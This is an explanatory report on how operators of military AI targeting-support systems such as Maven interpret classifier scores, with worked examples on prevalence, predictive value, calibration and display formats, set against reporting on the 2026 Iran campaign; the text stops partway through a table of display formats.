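# Operators of AI decision-support systems: understanding probabilities, workload, and the studies needed before military use

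## The operator, the classifier and the decision to be tested

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for instance to help air-defence crews detect objects in the sky, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang recount in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024). The older systems followed fixed rules. Many newer ones use programs trained on large datasets to find, label and rank possible targets. The three researchers are wary of the word "support" because in many cases the software appears to weaken the person's part in the decision. Whether it helps a particular operator depends on what that operator sees, understands and has time to do, all of which a study can measure.

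### One case, from image to approval

In an invented case, a drone films a road at dusk, and one frame shows a long vehicle under trees. It could be a missile launcher or a timber lorry.

Quite possibly nobody has looked at the frame yet. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), repeats an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. So the frame goes first to a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category. The classifier computes a score for "launcher", here 0.82. This score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 82% of all the vehicles that score about 0.82 are launchers.

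The system then compares each vehicle's score with a threshold. If the developers set the threshold at 0.70, a vehicle that scores higher produces an alert and one that scores lower does not. The operator may be unable to see or change the threshold, although it determines which alerts appear on the screen. Lowering it raises the hit rate (the share of real launchers that the system flags) and usually also the false-alarm rate (the share of other vehicles that the system flags).

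At 0.82, our vehicle passes the threshold and an alert appears. On the Maven Smart System, the main US example, the alert is a labelled yellow box around the object. Some systems also show a displayed confidence, a number, word or symbol indicating how certain the classification is in this one case. CSIS describes Maven's boxes and labels but doesn't mention a displayed confidence, so it is unclear from its account whether Maven operators see one. An operator would also want to know the predictive value of the alerts, which is the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers. This depends on prevalence, the share of all vehicles on the road that are launchers. Where launchers are very rare, even a good classifier can flag mostly lorries.

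The operator then checks the label and can accept it, correct it, reject it, or look for more evidence. Verification means checking the recommendation against evidence that does not come from the machine, such as a second sensor, an older photograph or an observer on the ground.

Two operators who see equally well may still decide differently here, because one demands more evidence before calling something a target. Psychologists call that demand the response criterion and separate it from discriminability, the ability to tell targets from non-targets at all. The usual measure of discriminability is

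d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. An operator with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. So does one with 93% hits and 31% false alarms. The second operator is no better at seeing launchers, only readier to report them.

If the operator accepts the label, the vehicle becomes a candidate target. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations of Maven in which the user selects a detected target and compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same interface. A commander who approves at this point is judging a case that the classifier, the threshold and the operator have already shaped.

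Real targeting has more people in it than this. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, which follows the journalist Shashank Joshi, lists six steps:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list.
3. A weapons specialist matches munitions to targets.
4. A lawyer advises on consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
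6. Operations staff issue the orders.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that human reviewers check targets chosen in advance again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. US doctrine also includes target vetting, a check of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as optional. A study of "the operator" therefore has to specify which person it examines and at which step, because an analyst who confirms labels and an officer who approves a list see different things and can make different mistakes.

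### Why a test of the classifier is not enough

Reduce the case to two answers, launcher or no launcher, and two responses to the machine's advice. This leaves four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct decision | Error: the operator overrules a machine that was right |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error: the operator follows a machine that was wrong | Correct decision: the operator catches the mistake |

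Automation bias appears in the lower left cell. The term covers both following wrong advice and missing something because the machine did not flag it. The absence of an alert is also a form of advice. Researchers call acting on an alert compliance and holding back when there is no alert reliance. The upper right cell can point to algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants, so a single rejection is not enough to establish it.

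A test of the classifier alone shows how many cases fall in each row. It cannot show how they divide between the columns. Write c for the share of advice that is correct, a for the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and b for the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The operator and classifier together are then right in this share of cases:

joint accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)(1 − b)

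Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time. An operator who accepts 98% of its correct advice and 90% of its wrong advice will be right 89.2% of the time, slightly less often than the classifier alone. If the same operator accepted only 40% of the wrong advice, the figure would rise to 94.2%. A suspicious operator who accepts 80% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice will be right only 80% of the time. These figures are invented, but the rule is general. The operator's check raises accuracy only when (1 − b)/(1 − a) is greater than c/(1 − c), where a is the share of correct advice the operator accepts, b is the share of wrong advice the operator accepts, and c is the classifier's accuracy. With a 90% classifier, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one. That is difficult, particularly if the bad light that misled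 the classifier also misleads the operator.

This kind of accuracy counts all errors equally, but letting a launcher go and destroying a lorry with its driver have different consequences. A commander may gladly accept some loss of accuracy to prevent the second. A study therefore has to report errors separately for real targets and for non-targets.

Published figures for Maven show the same gap. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The data are old, and the software has probably changed since. Even when the data were new, nobody could have used these figures to work out how an analyst performs while looking at Maven's boxes.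 The boxes might draw attention to vehicles that the analyst would have missed, or they might equally lead a good analyst to accept a wrong label.

Finding this out requires a human-factors study, which examines people doing a task with the equipment they will use. It measures four things that a classifier test does not. Comprehension is whether operators can state correctly what an output means, for instance that 0.82 is not the chance that a strike would be lawful. Decisions are the accept and reject rates in the table. Time is how long each decision takes and how much of that is spent on verification. Workload is the demand that all the operator's tasks place on limited attention and time. An operator may understand the score and still accept cases without checking them when forty more are waiting, so a comprehension test cannot replace the other three measurements. Before the study starts,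 its planners should also set an acceptance criterion, a result that the system and its operators must reach before their use is approved.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is a map-based platform that the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. CSIS cites a report that the system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. According to Defense One, the system generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards.

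US and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the US calls Operation Epic Fury. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the war was still unresolved in late November.

Officials have confirmed some details of how AI is used in this campaign. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI tools reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, though DefenseScoop noted that he named no system. A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combines data that commanders once gathered from eight or nine systems and takes them from identifying a target to acting on it, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley later stated in a sworn declaration that Maven workflows had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions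 on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The Debrief quotes the passage, and Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the document is authentic. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare.

These statements all concern speed and volume. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor (2026) covered its record in the war.

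Claims about what the software recommended come mostly from the press. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported from its sources that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that the system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Defense One, again following Joshi, reports instead that Claude connects other parts of the system and does not itself recommend targets. Press reports name Claude as the model, but Stanley's declaration credits Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, so even the model's identity is in some doubt. The most important press claim for this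 subject comes from Bloomberg's investigation of the strike on a school in Minab, which reported that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* attributes the claim to officials. This allegation concerns the lower left cell of the table, and no published measurement accompanies it.

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and reviewers may have checked the fixed targets days earlier. The review time per target could be much longer than 86 seconds, or shorter for some moving targets.

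CSIS has the best public evidence on productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour or judgment. The exercise result, as CSIS presents it, is about staffing and pace. It does not show how often those 20 people caught a wrong label, and the hundredfold cut in staff is a reason to measure this.

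### Scores and sentences

Maven contains two kinds of AI, and they give an operator different things to judge. The vision models are classifiers, which label objects in images and assign each label a score, whether or not the screen shows it. A large language model, such as Claude or Grok, produces text. CSIS quotes a former Maven technology chief who said these models can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

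Suppose the operator in our case asks a language model for a summary and reads "Three launchers moved north overnight." The sentence may rest on scores of 0.95, 0.82 and 0.71, but it omits them and presents all three launchers as equally certain. The probabilities that a language model computes internally are for the next piece of text, not for the presence of a launcher. If the model writes "80% likely", that figure is also generated text and needs a calibration test like any other score.

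Researchers can test a classifier by varying the confidence it displays and checking whether operators' decisions change with it. A language model may display no such number, so researchers have to check which claims in its paragraph the operator believed, which ones the operator traced back to an image, and whether operators trusted a fluent paragraph more than a bare label based on the same evidence.

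### Does approval amount to control?

US officials answer concerns about these systems by saying that a human makes the final decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in March, and in April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans are always in the loop, as *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reported. Vice President Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must keep the final say, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. The retired general David Deptula, speaking to Task & Purpose, distinguished between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. He is concerned with whether commanders and operators retain "appropriate human judgment", a phrase close to the wording of the US directive on autonomy in weapons.

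The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard the opposing case on 16 September 2026. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and no serving defence official. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Three months before the hearing, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had connected control to workload, arguing that control has to extend to speed and scale, which must stay within users' cognitive capacities.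 A week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with concerns about faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Briseño (2026) in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

Cooper and the witnesses are partly talking about different things. Cooper's statement is about authority, and it can be true of every strike in the campaign. The witnesses' objection is about influence, specifically whether the officer who approved a target would have refused it if the recommendation had been wrong. An approval log cannot answer that question, because careful and hurried officers leave the same entry. An exercise can begin to answer it if planners mix wrong recommendations with right ones, keep the pace realistic and count how many of the wrong ones officers reject.

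## Working out what a classifier's output means in the field

Judging whether an operator was right to trust an alert requires knowing how often such alerts are correct. That share depends on how common the target is on a particular road as well as on the classifier, so someone has to work it out for that road before anyone designs a display.

### Ten thousand vehicles in one shift

Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles in a 12-hour shift and 100 of them are launchers, so prevalence is 1%. A classifier with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% correctly flags 90 launchers and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles. The operator has to check 585 alerts, about 49 an hour, and only about 15% of them are right.

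Now suppose the same classifier watches a road where 2,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers.

| | 100 launchers | 2,000 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alerts | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 82% |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 200 |
| Launchers among vehicles without an alert | about 1 in 940 | 1 in 39 |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, with a d′ of about 2.9, and only the road differs. Where launchers are common, an alert is more likely to be correct, but silence is less likely to mean that no launcher is present, so the last row moves in the opposite direction from the alerts.

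The general formula for predictive value is

predictive value = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p)),

where h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the prevalence. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to use by hand. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Then

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (h / f).

The likelihood ratio, h/f, is how many times more likely a launcher is to trigger an alert than another vehicle is. Here it is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%. Many people ignore the starting odds when they do this in their heads, and arrive at something near 90%.

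The odds form also shows that, at 1% prevalence, the likelihood ratio must be 99 for half the alerts to be right. If the hit rate stayed at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% to reach that ratio.

The other option is to change which vehicles the classifier checks. Suppose other intelligence narrows the search to 1,000 vehicles that include 80 of the launchers. The same classifier then produces 72 true alerts and 46 false ones, so 61% of its alerts are right, but the search excludes the other 20 launchers.

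### One score on two roads

An alert is the same whether a vehicle barely passed the threshold or scored 0.99. A displayed confidence score is more specific, but it depends on an assumed prevalence of such vehicles.

Suppose the developers calibrated the classifier on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers. In that set, 90% of the vehicles that scored 0.90 really were launchers. The starting odds there were 1 to 1 and the final odds 9 to 1, so the image itself was worth a factor of 9. On a road where 1% of vehicles are launchers, the same image turns odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 99. The vehicle is a launcher with a probability of about 8%. In general,

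corrected odds = odds from the score × (prior odds in the field / prior odds in the calibration data).

| Score, calibrated where 50% were launchers | Probability where 20% are launchers | Probability where 1% are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 53% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 50% |

The long vehicle under the trees, which the classifier scored at 0.82, is slightly more likely than not to be a launcher if it is on the busier military road, but almost certainly something else if it is on the ordinary road.

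*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same correction for medical classifiers, and adds that an error in the original score stays the same size in log-odds when prevalence changes. If vehicles scoring 0.90 had been launchers only 80% of the time in the calibration data, the corrected figure would be 4% instead of 8%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) demonstrates the correction in a simulation where two classes were equally common in the original data and one then rose to 80%. The uncorrected probabilities no longer matched the outcomes, and a Bayes correction restored the match almost exactly.

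All this holds only if nothing but prevalence has changed. Statisticians call this label shift, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) illustrates it with a disease that is more common in one population than another but has the same symptoms in both. Here, it means that launchers and other vehicles on the new road each look like their counterparts in the calibration data. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial check using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen launcher scores higher than a randomly chosen other vehicle. Label shift leaves AUC unchanged, so a different AUC in the field rules it out, though an equal AUC does not prove that only prevalence has changed.

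The correction needs two prevalences. Developers can report the one in their calibration data, and *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that correction depends on it. The prevalence in the field is harder, since nobody has counted the launchers. One method works backwards from the share of vehicles that the classifier flags, r:

p = (r − f) / (h − f).

In the example r is 5.85%, and the formula correctly returns 1%. But if the real false-alarm rate on this road is 4% and the planners still assume 5%, they will estimate 1% from the same 585 alerts when the true figure is about 2%. If the real rate is 6%, 585 alerts are fewer than lorries alone should produce. At low prevalence, the estimate depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which develops a more elaborate estimator, also warns that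 classifier probabilities are often overconfident and need calibration first. It is probably more honest to give a range. If the planners can say only that between 0.5% and 2% of the vehicles are launchers, then between 8% and 27% of the alerts are right.

### Measuring calibration

Testers usually check a classifier's calibration with a reliability diagram. They run the classifier on cases with known answers, sort the cases into bins by displayed confidence, and plot the share correct in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the classifier is overconfident.

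Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, give the standard form:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. Take 200 invented cases. In one bin of 100 the average confidence is 0.90 and 80 are right, and in another bin of 100 it is 0.60 and 65 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.075. Average confidence minus average accuracy is only 0.025, because overconfidence in the first bin partly cancels underconfidence in the second. That signed difference is still worth reporting, since ECE does not show the direction of the error.

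ECE depends on how the testers draw the bins. It is also sensitive to small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

A more serious problem is that a useless score can be well calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can achieve calibration by giving the base rate for every input. In our road example, the screen would show 1% beside all 10,000 vehicles. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a similar case in a real model. A small model that answers questions about images stated an average confidence of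 0.87 to 0.90 under every condition tested. On clear photographs it was right 99% of the time, so the reliability diagram looked fine. Yet its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while its internal token probabilities separated them well. The clear set contained only one error, which is very little evidence, but the same difference appeared under heavy blur, where there were seven errors.

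When targets are rare, a low overall ECE can hide a large error among the alerts. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the 9,415 vehicles it does not flag, and shows 0.90 on each of its 585 alerts, of which 15% are right. ECE over the whole shift is (585/10,000) × 0.75, or about 0.04, which is close to the averages of 0.034 and 0.038 that Lehmann and colleagues report for two groups of models they regard as well calibrated on clean images. Yet the probability shown on every alert is 75 percentage points too high. Testers need to measure calibration among the alerts separately, and with enough cases. Estimating the accuracy of a bin near 90% to within three percentage points either way takes roughly 385 confirmed answers.

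### Why raw network scores are often not probabilities

A neural network first produces one unbounded number per category, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive scores that sum to one:

score for category k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where z_k is the logit for category k. The results look like probabilities, but nothing in this arithmetic compares them with how often the answers are right. Logits of 2 for "launcher" and 0 for "lorry" give 0.88. Double the first one and the score becomes 0.98, with the same winner. Standard training rewards higher scores for the correct category even on examples that the network already labels correctly, so it tends to push logits apart. *PaRCE* (2024) notes that the top score therefore tends to sit very close to one.

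Developers commonly correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T. They choose T using labelled cases that they kept out of training. With T = 2, the 0.98 falls back to 0.88. The ranking of the categories doesn't change, so the classifier still assigns the same labels.

Whatever the value of T, softmax scores must sum to one over the listed categories, so a vehicle that is not on the list still gets a label from it. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) describes a test on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, in which a network trained on five of the vehicles and then classified all ten. Its top softmax scores did not reliably distinguish the unfamiliar vehicles from the familiar ones.

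Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, distinguish two reasons for doubt that a single score combines. An image may resemble the training data but lack the features needed to tell a launcher from a lorry, or it may resemble nothing in the training data. An operator might respond to the first problem by asking for a sharper image, and to the second by ignoring the label. Some methods test for unfamiliarity directly by measuring how far an image lies from the training examples. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) reports that such distances are more reliable than softmax scores for radar images of ships.

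### New terrain, sensors and decoys

Correcting for prevalence cannot help when the vehicles or the images of them have changed. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a network learned to name 40 civilian vehicle models from radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It was right on 96.8% of other images from those two places, but on only 22.8% of images from a factory site, a town and woodland.

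Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. Its accuracy was still 75.6% in the original places, but 6.9% in the new ones, where guessing would give 2.5%. Much of the original accuracy could therefore have come from the ground around the vehicle. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new places to 30.8%, which suggests that the background had been causing errors there.

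Accuracy also depends on the sensor angle. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Gaps in the reference library produced the result most relevant to an operator. When the network had images of 30 models at the test angle but the nearest images of the other ten were 45 degrees away, it identified those ten correctly only 9% of the time. It labeled almost 90% of their images as one of the 30 models. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded labels and not scores, so it is unclear what confidence an operator would have seen. His proposed remedy does not require a better network. The system already records the sensor angle, so it can send a case to an analyst whenever the nearest library image is too far from that angle.

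An enemy can also cause the change on purpose. Tomsett and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a classifier has learned to tell vehicles apart by their camouflage, and the enemy starts using a new pattern. They add that there may be too little time during a real operation to label enough new images for retraining.

Decoys raise the false-alarm rate. A much better classifier might have the same 90% hit rate but give false alarms on only 0.1% of ordinary vehicles. On the road with 100 launchers, 90% of its alerts would be right. Replacing 200 of the lorries with decoys that trigger alerts as often as real launchers do would cut that figure to 32%, even though the number of launchers stays the same. If the decoys get the same scores as launchers, raising the alert threshold won't separate them.

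### How well calibrated current systems are

How well an image classifier's confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on whether the test images resemble the training images. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier on top, on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. On clean pictures, they averaged 84% accuracy and were well calibrated. Simulated cloud of medium severity cut accuracy to 34%, and the heaviest cloud cut it to 15%, while confidence fell much less. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud.

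The standard fixes did little. For the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images, expected calibration error (ECE) under medium cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling fitted on clean images and 0.403 after. There was almost no gain from setting aside the least confident 10% of cases, as a system would if it sent only doubtful cases to a person, as the corruption grew, because many wrong answers had high confidence scores. The clouds were synthetic and the researchers did not retrain the underlying networks, so the exact figures may not transfer to a fielded system.

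Hekler and colleagues, however, found several newer networks underconfident on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Moderate changes in the images improved the newer networks' calibration, because the usual drift towards overconfidence offset their underconfidence. Under severe changes, recalibrating a network could make its calibration worse. When the researchers retrained networks on medical images, the older pattern returned, and calibration error rose along with mistakes. A launcher classifier trained on scarce military images is probably more like the medical networks than the ImageNet ones, though neither study tested one.

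Roschewitz and colleagues had more encouraging results from 420 classifiers, which they trained for eight tasks and tested on real changes of place, scanner and population. Networks that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and averaging several networks helped further. Lehmann and colleagues found pretraining on satellite images no more protective than pretraining on photographs, but this does not contradict the benefit of pretraining because they had no networks trained from scratch on the same tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under the original ones, so planners may have to choose which conditions the displayed number should fit.

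Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, but how well it matches their accuracy varies widely by model and task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. The models were underconfident on easy questions, but on the hardest version of a task about human lifespans, their confidence was 34% and their accuracy was 10%.

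Newer models can do better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the one human tester. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

A good result on one set of questions is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chances of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved 10%. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since they tended to be higher for the problems it solved, but this rests on only nine solutions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested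 six frontier models on guessing writers' ages, and for five of them stated confidence gave no useful indication of correctness.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the written analysis that a model gave of an image and found that the model's stated confidence mostly stayed about the same. Training meant to improve calibration made the confidence even less responsive to the analysis. None of these tests involved military targets, so a fielded model would need its own tests.

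### Two outputs from one image

An operator who doubts an alert may check another program and find that it also labels the vehicle a launcher. How much this agreement should raise the operator's confidence depends on whether the two programs make the same mistakes.

Suppose the second program also has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If its errors are unrelated to the first program's, the operator can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the two likelihood ratios, 18 × 18. Both programs flag 81 of the 100 launchers and about 25 of the other vehicles, so 77% of the vehicles flagged by both are launchers. If the second program makes exactly the same errors as the first, it flags the same 585 vehicles, and still only 15% of them are launchers.

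Most real pairs of programs fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the second program flags 95% of the launchers that the first one found, and 60% of the other vehicles that the first one wrongly flagged. The double alerts then include about 86 launchers and 297 other vehicles, so 22% of them are correct. An operator who treats the programs as independent will believe that 77% are correct.

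Two programs that read the same image may make the same errors even if their designs differ, because the image's shadows, bad light and background affect both. Shaya compared a network pretrained on photographs with one pretrained on radar images, and both relied on the ground around the vehicles. With the vehicles removed, they still scored 73% and 79% on MSTAR. He did not count how often both were wrong about the same image, but they shared this weakness. Similarly, Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers that all used the same features from the same network, and much of the overconfidence remained.

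Operators can also double-count evidence from a single classifier. They might treat thirty video frames of one lorry as thirty independent sightings. They might also count a language model's statement that "a launcher moved north" as further evidence of a launcher, even if the model based that identification only on the classifier's label "launcher".

The score may also already reflect some of what the operator knows. In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a soldier's tablet gives a group of men a 59% chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. The article advises him to combine this number with what he understands of the local situation. That is sound if he knows something the software did not use. But if he raises his estimate because the men are in a dangerous area, he counts their location twice. Correcting a score for prevalence when the developers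 have already done so is also double-counting.

Developers can measure the overlap by running both programs on the same confirmed cases and recording how often the second flags vehicles that the first wrongly flagged. That rate, 60% in the example, then replaces the second program's 5% false-alarm rate in the calculation. A check that does not depend on the image, such as an observer on the ground, may be much closer to independent. If the observer had the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, their agreement would raise the probability from 15% to 77%.

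## Choosing a display and checking that operators understand it

On the road with 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, about 15% of the classifier's alerts are correct. The operator's screen could show this as a number, a word, a colour or a list of things the vehicle might be. Operators must understand whichever form the designers choose, and people misread such figures in a few well-known ways.

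### How people misread the figures

Suppose operators read the hit rate (90%), the false-alarm rate (5%) and the prevalence (1%) in a briefing, then estimate how likely a flagged vehicle is to be a launcher. An operator who neglects prevalence and treats launchers and other vehicles as equally common will answer 95%. One who mistakes the hit rate for the predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, will answer 90%, an error psychologists call the inverse fallacy.

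Neglect of prevalence and the inverse fallacy lead to similar answers here, but *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) describes an earlier experiment that separated them. The experiment used two equally common categories, so neglecting prevalence could not cause errors, yet most people still got the answers wrong. In one problem of this kind, 42% of group A and 2% of group B have some attribute. The probability that a person with the attribute belongs to group A is 95%, but someone who commits the inverse fallacy would answer 42%. An operator who makes the same mistake can therefore trust a good alert too little as well as a poor one too much.

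Experts also misjudge probabilities. Mandel cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians estimated the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at roughly ten times the correct figure of about 8%.

Another mistake is to read the score for one vehicle as the accuracy of the whole system. On our road, the classifier labels about 95% of all vehicles correctly, because most are lorries and it raises no alert for them. A program that never raised an alert would be right 99% of the time. Neither figure helps an operator judge an alert that has a 15% chance of being right.

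People may also round a probability to a yes or a no. Eichler and Thompson, writing in War on the Rocks, expect some soldiers to treat "59 percent hostile" as a coin toss and others to treat it as a near certainty. They offer no data, but a comprehension test could easily show whether this happens.

### Which figures to disclose

The choice of which figure to display matters, and it comes before the choice of format. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three kinds of figure in an experiment with 60 university students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while simulated drones supplied four new photographs every ten seconds. A detector announced "Danger" when it registered a person in one of them. The students could see only the joystick task or the photographs at any moment, and each switch took half a second, so checking the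 detector took time away from the joystick task.

Each student worked through 50 rounds with a weaker detector (d′ = 1.5) and 50 with a stronger one (d′ = 3). A threat was present in 30% of rounds. The researchers told one group the detector's overall accuracy and another its predictive values, meaning how often it was right when it gave an alert and when it was silent. They told the third group the detector's hit rate and its correct-rejection rate, the share of harmless rounds in which it stayed silent.

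| Figures disclosed | Weaker detector | Silent rounds left unchecked | Stronger detector | Silent rounds left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Predictive values (alert, silence) | 54%, 92% | 84% | 78%, 97% | 91% |
| Hit rate, correct-rejection rate | 87%, 69% | 38% | 93%, 89% | 60% |

All three groups had equally good detectors, but the students shown hit and correct-rejection rates kept leaving the joystick to look at photographs that were almost always empty. With the weaker detector, their combined score on the two tasks averaged 9.9 out of 15, compared with 10.6 for the group shown overall accuracy and 11.0 for the group shown predictive values. The last two groups' combined scores did not differ reliably, and the type of figure shown had no reliable effect on how accurately students detected threats.

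If all silent rounds look alike, the best policy is to check the photographs in all of them or in none, depending on how serious a miss would be. Du and colleagues' ideal is therefore debatable, since it leaves the photographs unchecked in 92% or 97% of silent rounds, matching how often silence is correct. The scores are better evidence, and they count against disclosing hit rates alone.

Before the experiment began, every student had to calculate the assigned figures correctly from a practice example, so the third group knew what a hit rate was. But the researchers did not tell these students the prevalence, so they could not convert the hit rate into the predictive value they needed. On a road where only 1% of vehicles are launchers, the hit rate would be even more misleading than it was at 30%. Planners should do the conversion beforehand, and the screen should show the predictive value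 for the road in question.

### One alert in six formats

The table shows six ways to present an alert that has a 15% chance of being right.

| Format | What the operator sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Very unlikely to be a launcher" | Whether the chance is nearer 5% or 20% |
| Percentage | "15%" | Which vehicles the 15% refers to |
| Count | "15 of 100 such alerts are launchers" | Anything that sets this vehicle apart from the other 99 |
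| Coloured band | A green border | Differences within a band |
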